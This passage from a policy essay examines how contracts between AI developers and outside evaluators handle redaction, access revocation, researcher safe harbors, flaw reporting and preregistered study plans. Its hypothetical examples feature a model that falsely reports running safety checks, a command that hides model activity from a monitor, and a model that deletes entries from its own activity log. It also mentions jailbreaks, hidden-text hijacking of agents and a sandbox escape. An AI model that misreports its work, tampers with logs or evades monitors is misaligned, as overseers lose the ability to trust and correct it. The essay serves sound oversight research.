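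The rule against redacting findings for being unfavorable is weaker than it looks because enforcing it requires proving the developer's motive. If a training record is both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, the developer can cite the sensitivity, and the evaluator can't prove that embarrassment was the deciding reason. The rule would be stronger if the contract also required the developer to accept a substitute sentence that keeps the finding and removes only the sensitive detail.

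**Transluce's agreement with OpenAI** lets OpenAI ask for redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so this wording hardly limits what OpenAI may ask to remove. Transluce's editorial control offsets this to some extent. It is also unclear how binding OpenAI's requests are. Transluce writes that OpenAI may "request" redactions, which suggests that Transluce could decline, but it also warns that redactions could constrain its ability to share its full evidence.

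A hypothetical report shows how much the choice matters. An evaluator gives a released model 200 tasks and asks it after each one what it did. In 30 cases, the model falsely claims to have run a safety check. The evaluator also has internal training records, which show that an early checkpoint did this in 4 of 200 trials. The rate rose after the developer added training tasks that rewarded the model for reporting success. An engineer had warned colleagues about those tasks. The draft report also mentions a command that hides the model's activity from a monitor, a lawyer's memo about whether to tell customers, and the outside firm that supplied the training tasks.

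| Passage in the draft | Security and privacy only | Amodei's four grounds | Transluce's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 200 trials on the released model | Stays | Stays | Should stay |
| The command that defeats the monitor | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| The rise from 4 to 30 in 200 during training | Stays | Open to dispute as commercially sensitive | Can go |
| How the training tasks worked | Stays | Can go | Can go |
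| The engineer's warning | Stays without the name | Stays unless it reveals a method | Can go |
| The lawyer's memo | Stays | Goes | Can go |
| The supplier's name | Stays | Can go if the contract with the supplier is confidential | Can go |

If the developer could redact only for security and privacy, the published passage might read:

> The model misled testers in 30 of 200 trials. Before the developer added tasks that rewarded reports of success, the figure was 4 in 200. An engineer warned of this effect at the time.

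Under Amodei's four grounds, if the developer used them fully but fairly, readers might see:

> The model misled testers in 30 of 200 trials. Internal records indicate that the behavior became more common during training. The developer removed details of the training as commercially sensitive.

And if a developer used the wording in Transluce's agreement to its limit:

> The model misled testers in 30 of 200 trials. The developer removed internal evidence that was important to our explanation of the cause.

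The count survives all three, partly because it would be futile to remove it. Anyone can buy access to the released model and repeat the trials. The training records are the part that outsiders can't reproduce, and they matter more for judging the next model. A customer who reads "30 of 200" learns to check the model's work. A reader who also knows the cause can ask whether the developer still uses those training tasks, and why nobody acted on the engineer's warning. (The checkpoint figures could also fall under OpenAI's bar on results about internal-only models.)

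Small redactions can also make a result harder to judge. If a developer removes the number of trials and leaves only a 15% rate of misleading answers, readers can't tell how precise that figure is. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 11% to 21% if the evaluator saw 30 misleading answers in 200 trials, but about 5% to 36% if the evaluator saw 3 in 20.

Grounds for redaction can be too narrow. A developer that couldn't keep a lawyer's memo out of the published report would never let the evaluator see it, and might withhold the training records too. The report would then have no redactions but would contain less information.

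### What Anthropic redacted in November 2026

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic seriously tested a broad redaction right. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

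METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is about as broad as the wording in Transluce's agreement and broader than Amodei's four grounds, though METR had started work before the September essay appeared. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

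METR could still publish a good deal, including its benchmark evidence. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The benchmark evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

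That estimate drew partly on unreleased models, so Anthropic allowed some results about internal models into the public text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader who looked only at released models could see a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The internal results make that reading hard to defend.

But the benchmark evidence isn't strong enough to settle the matter alone. Under other reasonable choices of method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers brought it down to 1.4. METR's judgment that the true figure is near 2 drew on more than benchmarks, but Anthropic removed much of the other evidence. METR also reported finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That may be the most consequential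 claim in the study, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't see which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them.

There is little sign that Anthropic used its right to redact to hide criticism. The company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic let METR publish all of this, along with a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models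 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under terms that gave it less formal protection. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review altogether and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, in what they called a relatively lightweight review, while the November team had seen some of the company's most sensitive data. An evaluator with deep access may therefore have a larger share of its evidence redacted than one that saw little.

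Limiting Anthropic's redactions to security and privacy would probably have helped a great deal in November. Amodei's four grounds would have helped much less, because the company's stated reason easily fits "commercially sensitive". For evaluators, the main benefit of negotiating a change from "any non-public information" to the four grounds is that the developer could no longer redact without giving a reason. The change is unlikely to recover the kind of evidence that METR lost.

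### The case for commercial secrecy

Anthropic's reason for the cuts deserves consideration. Data on how a company divides its computing power among kinds of training, and on which kind works best, would help rivals decide where to spend their own money. Brinsa cites an Associated Press report in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, argued that other labs could learn from the details how to go faster. If METR is right that AI research is already accelerating, publishing the methods behind the acceleration would spread it to more companies, some of them less careful. People who worry about the speed of AI development therefore also have a reason to want that material withheld.

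Developers also give more access when they can protect sensitive information. METR got more access than it had expected. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all.

As with findings about unreleased models, though, the argument is much stronger for methods than for results. Publishing METR's figure of 1.9 discloses how the pace has changed, but not what anyone did to change it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research argues that training data is sensitive mainly in bulk, which suggests that a developer could often let an evaluator describe a few examples. Redacted material also loses commercial value over time, so a contract can set a date from which it can be published.

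A developer asking for a commercial redaction could explain how a competitor would use the passage, and why giving a ratio or range instead, or publishing the passage later, wouldn't solve the problem. In November the public got only a general explanation. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

### What a materiality statement can and cannot do

METR's contract gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Outsiders know that most of the best evidence is missing because METR disclosed this. Otherwise, many readers would have assumed that the benchmark analysis was all the evidence METR had, and judged its conclusions too confident for the data.

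Materiality statements vary in detail. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is reassuring but doesn't show readers what the companies removed. For the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato named the redacted items: details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. A list like that lets readers consider for themselves whether the cuts mattered, since someone may think a longer reasoning extract matters more than METR does. The November assessment has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. But METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic asked it to remove.

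Whether the statement works depends on its exact wording. Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted our conclusions". Read literally, this could miss what happened in November, when METR freely published its highest-level conclusions but not the evidence for them. An evaluator in that position could truthfully report that the restrictions hadn't changed its conclusions. Transluce probably means something broader, because it mentions this right just after warning that redactions could limit the evidence it shares. Still, METR's test is safer because it covers findings that depend on redacted information. A contract should also let the evaluator issue the statement without the developer's approval, because the developer could otherwise redact the statement too.

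Even a perfect statement doesn't let readers check the evaluator's explanation. In the example of the misleading model, readers may learn that the missing records were important to that explanation, but they still can't tell whether the new training tasks caused the rise or merely arrived at the same time. They also can't notice a mistake that the evaluator missed. The problem is worse when experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another group of experts might have read it differently, but none has seen it. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

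Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the general argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The essay argues that the study of how AI systems might escape human control is still young and has no settled methods of measurement, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. A financial auditor can report that the accounts are in order without publishing every invoice, because accountants broadly agree on what "in order" means. Evaluators of AI models have no such agreement yet, so their readers need the evidence more than an auditor's readers do.

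Showing the full text to a few more people who must keep it confidential partly makes up for redactions. Transluce's complete findings will go to the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. Anthropic (2025) tried something similar with its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. It cut material that could aid misuse or was commercially sensitive, but METR read the unredacted text and judged the cuts justified on balance. Such readers can't make the evidence public, but they can catch an unfair redaction or a weak inference.

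A committee of the British Parliament is now asking for this kind of access to the November assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to request the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeated that the missing information could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, conceding that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would hold it in confidence. Rivals would not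 see a report held in confidence, so Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker against this request than against publication, unless the company doubts that the committee would keep the report confidential. Byrne has asked for the report by December 11.

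## Protection from losing access or facing legal action

A developer that cannot block or redact a damaging report can still refuse the evaluator future access, cancel a study halfway through, or suspend the account of a researcher who never signed an access agreement. In some cases it could also sue. Evaluators know this, so they may soften a report even if the developer never makes a threat.

### A ban on revoking access because of the findings

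Charnock and colleagues want agreements to set the evaluator's access rights before the work begins. This would make it harder for a developer to restrict access during a review or stop the evaluator from following up on a worrying result. They also list terms for revoking access among the security controls a developer may need, but don't describe a procedure for doing so. The following clause is an example of such a procedure, and its time limits are again guesses.

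> Before the agreed term ends, the Developer may suspend, reduce or end the Evaluator's access only for a material breach of this agreement, a specific security risk or a legal requirement. It may not do so because of the Evaluator's findings or criticism. The Developer will give 14 days' written notice stating the ground and supporting facts. If the Evaluator corrects the breach within those 14 days, access continues. The Developer may suspend access at once to stop an immediate security risk, but must give written reasons within two days and restore access when the risk ends. If the Developer acts within six months of learning of an unfavorable finding, it must show that it would have taken the same step without that finding. The Evaluator may publish the stated ground and its own reply.

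Suppose an evaluator tells the developer that its model deletes entries from its own log, and three days later the evaluator's accounts stop working. If the contract lets either side end the work at any time, the evaluator has no basis for challenging this. Under the example clause, the developer must give a ground, such as that the evaluator broke the rules by copying a transcript to its own laptop. The evaluator can then delete the copy, confirm this in writing and continue working. If it had sent the transcript to a journalist, it could not undo the breach, and the developer could rightly end its access.

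A material breach is one serious enough to undermine the agreement. The word "material" is needed because embedded evaluators may work under so many rules that a developer looking for a violation will probably find one. Charnock and colleagues mention company-managed devices, session limits, escorted access and restrictions on taking copies offsite, along with logs of the evaluator's activity, which the developer could search for violations.

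The clause also covers reductions in access, since a developer can end a study without canceling it by lowering the query limit, no longer approving interviews, or leaving data requests unanswered until the six weeks are up. Written reasons help because they commit the developer to one explanation early. If the developer cites security in March and staff shortages in May, the evaluator can point to the change.

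The hardest question is who has to prove the motive. Normally, the side that claims a breach of contract must prove it, so the evaluator would have to show what the developer's managers were thinking, using emails that only the developer holds. The example clause puts the burden of proof on the developer for six months after an unfavorable finding. A developer with a good reason could meet it by showing that it had decided to act before it saw the finding, or that it had cut off another evaluator for the same violation. An evaluator that has breached the contract might rush out a critical finding to gain this protection, but that wouldn't help if the breach was serious and the developer treats such breaches consistently.

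Even a well-drafted clause protects only the access that the contract already grants. When a six-week study ends, the developer can decline another for any reason and does not have to explain why. If asked, it can say that its priorities have changed, whether or not that is true. METR's March pilot at Anthropic was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission such reviews when they expect favorable results.

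A contract could bar the developer from refusing to renew because of a researcher's findings, but a developer with no duty to renew can nearly always give another reason. Agreeing in advance on events that require a new review may work better. Charnock and colleagues suggest a large jump in capability, a change to monitoring or a serious incident. The next study would then depend on these events rather than on how much the developer's managers liked the last report. However, often only the developer can see that such an event has occurred.

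Charnock and colleagues also say that evaluators should not accept payments "or other rewards" that depend on the outcome of an assessment. Inviting evaluators back only after a gentle report is in practice such a reward, though no contract would call it one.

### What candor can cost

A simple model with invented numbers helps compare the possible remedies. An evaluator does one engagement with a developer in each period, and each engagement is worth V to the evaluator. That value may include money, data, publications and the chance to study AI models that few others can see, so the model applies to unpaid evaluators too. The discount factor d is how much the evaluator values an engagement next period relative to the same engagement now. A critical report raises by q the chance that the developer never invites the evaluator back.

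Seen from today, the next engagement is worth d·V, the one after it d²·V, and so on. The series adds up to d·V/(1−d), and a critical report puts a share q of that at risk:

**Cost of candor = q·d·V/(1−d)**

If V is 100 and d is 0.8, the future relationship is worth 400. If q is 0.25, the researcher loses 100 by being candid, which is the value of one engagement. A ban on revoking access during a study doesn't change this figure, because the loss comes from future engagements that aren't yet under contract.

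| Arrangement | Assumption | Cost of candor |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, no guarantee | As above | 100 |
| Three further engagements guaranteed | The evaluator can lose only the fourth and later ones | About 51 |
| Four developers, each supplying a quarter of the work | Only the developer criticized reacts | 25 |
| Four developers, each supplying a quarter of the work | All four react as strongly | 100 |
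| An outside body assigns access | The developer has little influence, so q falls to 0.05 | 20 |

The guarantee reduces the cost of candor to q·d⁴·V/(1−d), or 51. The cost rises to 64 when two guaranteed engagements are left, to 80 when one is left, and back to the original 100 when none are left. A fixed term therefore protects the early reports best. To hold the cost at 51, the developer would have to add another guaranteed engagement before each report came out.

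This matters for the "ongoing access" that Amodei has promised at Anthropic. An open-ended arrangement that the developer can end at will gives the evaluator no more protection than the first row of the table, even if it sounds safer than a six-week contract. The model also omits the risk that evaluators on long stays grow close to the staff they work beside. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer should periodically review the findings.

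Having several clients protects an evaluator only if those clients react independently to a harsh report. Competing developers might welcome such a report about a rival, in which case the evaluator would lose little by publishing it. But they might also conclude that the evaluator would be just as harsh with them. Because so few companies build the most advanced models, an evaluator can't easily replace clients who think this way.

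Having an outside body assign access addresses the problem most directly, because the developer no longer picks its own evaluator. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes something like this for released models. Universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, would decide who gets access. Each organization would authorize its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse traced to its access keys. As a precedent, the paper cites the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. It also warns that developers might accept only a few partners or exclude the more critical ones. Either would raise q again.

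*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with standard terms of engagement, which would keep companies from shopping for favorable auditors. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit wouldn't assign auditors to developers, but it would punish auditors who went easy on a developer, so softening a report would be risky too.

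With rotation, an evaluator in the model would lose nothing by being candid, because it couldn't be invited back anyway. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear inspection, banking supervision and auditing use rotation or cooling-off periods. In AI, few organizations can do the work, and each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Rotation also gives a developer an excuse to drop an evaluator it dislikes, unless someone else chooses the successor.

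The model assumes that all engagements are equally valuable, that a lost client never returns and that a critical report brings the evaluator no benefit. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an evaluator known for soft reports may lose its readers and funders. If a reputation for candor were worth 60, the evaluator in the first row would still do better by softening its report, while the one with three guaranteed engagements would do better by publishing it in full. The model doesn't show which case is closer to reality, because q is unknown.

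### Safe harbors for researchers without an agreement

Most outside researchers have no access agreement. They use ordinary accounts, and the terms of service forbid much of what a safety test involves. For example, to find out whether a chatbot will help write malware, a researcher has to ask it to. Longpre and colleagues found that the leading companies' terms banned jailbreaks and similar tests, and let the companies close the account or take legal action.

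Two US laws create most of the legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. A developer could argue that tricking a model into breaking its rules violates the act, though how the act applies to attacks on AI models is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

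The **legal safe harbor** in the 2024 proposal is a public promise by the developer not to threaten or sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. The developer would treat their research as authorized under the computer fraud law, bring no claim under the copyright law, and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researchers, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

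In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, and leave other people's data alone. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A company's promise cannot prevent the government from prosecuting a researcher. This matters most for image models, because generating some kinds of images is a crime in some places, even if the purpose is to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance or protections.

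A legal safe harbor still leaves the developer free to close the researcher's account, which is more likely than a lawsuit and much cheaper. Under the **technical safe harbor**, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

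The paper's appendix sketches how this could work. Before starting, researchers file a form with their names, institution, access key, topics and timetable. If the developer's systems flag an account, staff look for a matching form and can suspend the account if there isn't one. Otherwise, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the prompts fit the stated topics, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If the developer still has concerns, it may suspend the account and give the institution its reasons. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a fixed time such as 30 days.

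Researchers can appeal a suspension without proving the company's motive, because the reviewer asks only whether the research was legitimate. A researcher who sends a thousand jailbreak prompts looks exactly like an attacker, so an automated system may suspend the account before anyone at the company knows what the research found. A ban on retaliation wouldn't help in that case because nobody retaliated, but an appeal would.

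Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals would gain nothing by posing as good-faith researchers, because the protection depends on what people actually did, which somebody can check afterward. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for accounts, where an impostor may do harm before the review ends. The form and the institutional check reduce that risk, but they disadvantage independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so that people harmed by a careless audit can still hold someone liable.

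Evaluators who have an access agreement also need legal protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract include a safe harbor for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The limits of the safe harbor need to be defined carefully. If an evaluator is testing a sandbox and the test agent escapes and reaches another company's server, the developer's promise may not cover the incident, and it doesn't bind the other company.

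### From safe harbors to flaw reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 follow-up by many of the same researchers, deals with what happens after an outsider finds a problem. It uses the word "flaw" broadly, for conditions or behavior that let a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The breadth matters because many existing protections cover only security vulnerabilities, such as a hole that lets a stranger read a customer's files. Those protections may not cover a flaw such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

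In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system on this idea after surveying 12 existing channels and consulting 49 experts. Researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw and had to fill in a separate form for each company it affected. Only 3 of the 12 channels accepted anonymous reports, which matter to anyone afraid of losing an account. The new system lets a researcher write one report, download it without giving a name, and choose whether to send it to several developers and public databases at once.

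Anonymity only partly replaces a safe harbor. A developer may be able to match an anonymous report to the account that sent the prompts, and a researcher who wants to publish eventually has to give their name. FLARE-AI's designers still call safe harbors essential.

### Who has adopted safe harbors

Developers have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal, mostly the legal part. The table shows the policies that Longpre and colleagues found at OpenAI, Meta and Cohere in early 2024. They found no safe harbor at Google, Inflection or Midjourney.

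| Developer or platform | What it protects | What it excludes or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (January 2024) | Security research, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Exactly which activities those phrases cover |
| Meta (March 2024) | Research on privacy and security flaws in its Llama 2 model, such as leaks of training data | Other safety research; Meta alone judges good faith |
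| Cohere (March 2024) | Stress tests and adversarial attacks, which its usage policy allows if researchers report harmful outputs immediately | Lawsuits, since the policy is a permission and not a safe harbor |
| Anthropic (February 2025) | Research on technical flaws in its websites, applications and other internet-facing systems | Adversarial testing of its models; Anthropic alone judges good faith |
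| HackerOne (January 2026) | Good-faith AI research at companies that opt in, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards | Systems the company doesn't own or control |

OpenAI's entry is the clearest sign that the proposal had an effect, because the company added the two phrases about model research after reading an early draft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is much narrower. It can protect a researcher who finds that Anthropic's website exposes customer data, but not one who finds that rewording a question gets Claude to give dangerous instructions, because the policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models. Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate email address, but the safe harbor doesn't cover the testing that produces them.

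The policy also protects researchers only if Anthropic decides, in its "sole determination", that they acted in good faith. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if they follow the rules. That helps, but a researcher planning a study can't rely on it, because Anthropic may withdraw the presumption after seeing the results. The rules also tell researchers not to disclose a flaw to anyone else until Anthropic gives written notice, and set no date for that notice. Anthropic says it supports public disclosure and wants only to coordinate the timing, and a 90-day limit would make that intention enforceable.

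The broadest wording comes from HackerOne, which runs programs for outsiders to report security flaws to its clients. It launched a safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if third parties bring claims, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) adds that these companies grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service.

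HackerOne's safe harbor also fixes the main weakness of Anthropic's wording, because a company that adopts it can't decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to accepted practice. The company also can't withdraw the protection retroactively. But adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems a company's program covers, so researchers have to check the program's scope as well as the badge on its page. HackerOne's explanation covers legal action but not keeping accounts open. It also doesn't name the companies that have opted in, so it is unclear whether any leading AI developer has.

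Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, differ from safe harbors. A bounty's scope determines which reports earn money, and researchers whose work falls outside it may or may not have legal protection. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It pays for reports of problems such as hidden text that hijacks another user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, and the announcement doesn't mention legal protection. OpenAI handles some jailbreak research through private programs. Researchers must apply to join its biology bounty and sign a confidentiality agreement. Those accepted gain permission to test but may give up some freedom to publish.

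*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Companies can now adopt better wording from HackerOne, but it doesn't include the technical half of the proposal.

### Suspensions and threats on record

Little has been published about developers acting against outside researchers, and much of it is anonymous. Longpre and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, most often at Midjourney. They withhold most details to protect the people involved, so readers can't tell how the researchers used the accounts or what reasons the companies gave.

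In January 2024, the artist Reid Southen and Gary Marcus published evidence of what they called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests, without warning or explanation. The suspensions cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another account. Midjourney also changed its terms to warn anyone whose knowing copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

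This looks like retaliation, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Southen is one of the paper's authors, and Midjourney's side is missing. The tests produced images that resembled copyrighted work, which could have broken a rule that applied to all users. Showing retaliation would require knowing whether Midjourney also suspended users who made similar images but didn't publish them. The case also shows a gap in the technical safe harbor, because an artist not affiliated with a recognized institution might have failed the eligibility check.

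In February 2024, OpenAI responded to a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* partly by alleging that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking. Safety researchers who use similar methods have reason to worry about this argument, although OpenAI made it to defend itself against a company that had already sued it, not to attack a researcher.

Fear can change research even when no account is suspended. In a talk also titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned researchers who worry about their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies they test. The 2024 paper adds that some choose milder tests or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and leave out people who gave up such research altogether. At a workshop that October, Harley Geiger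 of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said that real examples of research deterred by fear would greatly help the case for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

Recent signs are better for evaluators with access agreements. Unwelcome findings didn't end METR's access at Anthropic or OpenAI. METR's March pilot found holes in Anthropic's monitoring, and METR returned for a longer study in August. OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded evaluators in November, after METR had published its account of the Hugging Face attack. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and dropping it would attract more attention than dropping a small laboratory. A confidentiality agreement might also keep an evaluator that lost its access from telling anyone.

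Developers could improve this record themselves. Longpre and colleagues want the criteria and outcomes of the appeals process to be visible to the research community. If a developer published how many researchers it had suspended, why, and how many it had reinstated, outsiders could start to tell whether the suspensions came from an overactive filter or were punishment for criticism.

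## Registering the study plan in advance

An evaluator with secure access and a right to publish can still mislead readers, and perhaps itself, if it sees the results before choosing which tests to report. Preregistration limits that choice by requiring the evaluator to file a plan in advance, follow it as closely as it can, and report every departure from it.

Registering study plans in advance comes from clinical trials. Psychologists took it up after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies, as Vaccaro recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Critics blamed small, defensible choices, such as when to stop collecting data, more than fraud.

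AI evaluators have more of these choices, and each one takes seconds and costs cents to try. Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates closer to a number they have just seen. Vaccaro varied the model, the prompt, the question and a few other settings to produce 2,430 reasonable versions of one experiment. In some versions the models anchored more strongly than people usually do, in others they didn't anchor at all, and in others their estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could publish any of these versions with working code, and others could rerun it without learning that the rest existed.

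In a safety evaluation, the same freedom can distort findings in either direction. Suppose a harmless model has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm on each version of a test. An evaluator that tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm to report. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back can also keep trying versions until it finds one that a dangerous model passes.

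The case for registration is strongest for studies that need an access agreement, because outsiders cannot rerun a test on an unreleased model. Some economists whom Vaccaro quotes see little point in registering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, and defenders of open code add that anyone can rerun them, but few people do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairings in its data.

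### What a plan contains

Suppose an evaluator will soon get access to an unreleased model and wants to know whether the model tampers with the record of its own actions. Its plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry registered on March 1 |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model does not delete or alter entries in its own activity log |
| Model version | Checkpoint B, by its exact identifier, with the settings that the developer's staff use |
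| Access promised | Six weeks of queries, raw chains of thought and complete activity logs |
| Tasks | 30 office tasks that tempt the model to break a rule |
| Trials | 300 runs, ten for each task |
| Scoring | A script compares each log with a protected copy, and any missing or altered entry counts |
| Exclusions | The evaluator repeats a crashed run once and reports how many crashed |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 300 runs, whatever the results so far |
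| Earlier work | Two weeks of practice on a released model, with 12 versions of the instructions |
| Publication | One report by May 31 covering all 300 runs, whatever they show |

The number of trials matters because the behavior may be rare. If the model deletes entries in one run out of fifty, a study of 50 runs has a 36% chance of recording no deletions, while a study of 300 runs will almost certainly record at least one. The stopping rule keeps the evaluator from overstating the rate. An evaluator that stopped at the first deletion, and saw it on the tenth run, would report a rate of 10% rather than 2%.

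The plan needs an exact model identifier because a company can change a model without changing its name. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a preregistered study of three commercial models, the software checked the identifier after every query and stopped if it didn't match the plan. If another AI model does the scoring, researchers using Vaccaro's template are also asked for that model's version and instructions.

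The "earlier work" entry deals with researchers who cheat by exploring widely and then registering only the version that worked. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried first, though a dishonest researcher can lie about that. Access agreements offer a better check, because an evaluator can't query an unreleased model until the developer grants access. A plan dated before then can't have been fitted to the model's answers.

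### How a plan binds each side

If the report covers only 180 of the 300 runs, readers will ask about the other 120. They will also notice if the evaluator switches to a milder definition of tampering after counting the deletions.

A registered plan also limits the developer's freedom. If the developer withholds the activity logs halfway through, anyone can compare the access described in the plan with the access described in the report. If it shelves the study, anyone can see that May 31 has passed with no report. But the plan doesn't force the developer to release anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people who work with and without AI, warns that preregistration gives weak protection against selective reporting if researchers don't disclose the outcomes. Researchers therefore need the right to publish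 as well as a registered plan.

A developer that knows the plan will be public also has more reason to narrow it during negotiations. Readers would then see a modest plan, faithfully carried out. The evaluator could expose this by listing in the plan what it asked for and didn't get. The contract could also attach the plan and require whichever side changes it to publish a dated explanation. Without such a term, a developer that departs from the plan risks embarrassment but hasn't broken a promise.

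### A plan with one amendment

In the example, the developer updates its model in the third week. The evaluator leaves the original plan as it is and adds a note:

> Amendment 1, March 19. On March 17 the developer replaced checkpoint B with checkpoint C, which it described as a routine update. We had completed and scored 120 runs on B and found 3 deletions. We will report those runs separately and start a new set of 300 on C, with the same tasks and scoring. Our report will now appear by June 14.

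Suppose the evaluator then finds 1 deletion in 300 runs on checkpoint C. With the amendment, readers see both results, 3 in 120 and 1 in 300. Without it, the report might have given only the second figure, or pooled the two into 4 in 420, which describes neither model. Separate figures also make it harder for the developer to overstate the effect of its update, because readers can check whether the difference could be due to chance. If both checkpoints deleted entries at the same rate, at least three of the four deletions would still fall in the first 120 runs about 7% of the time.

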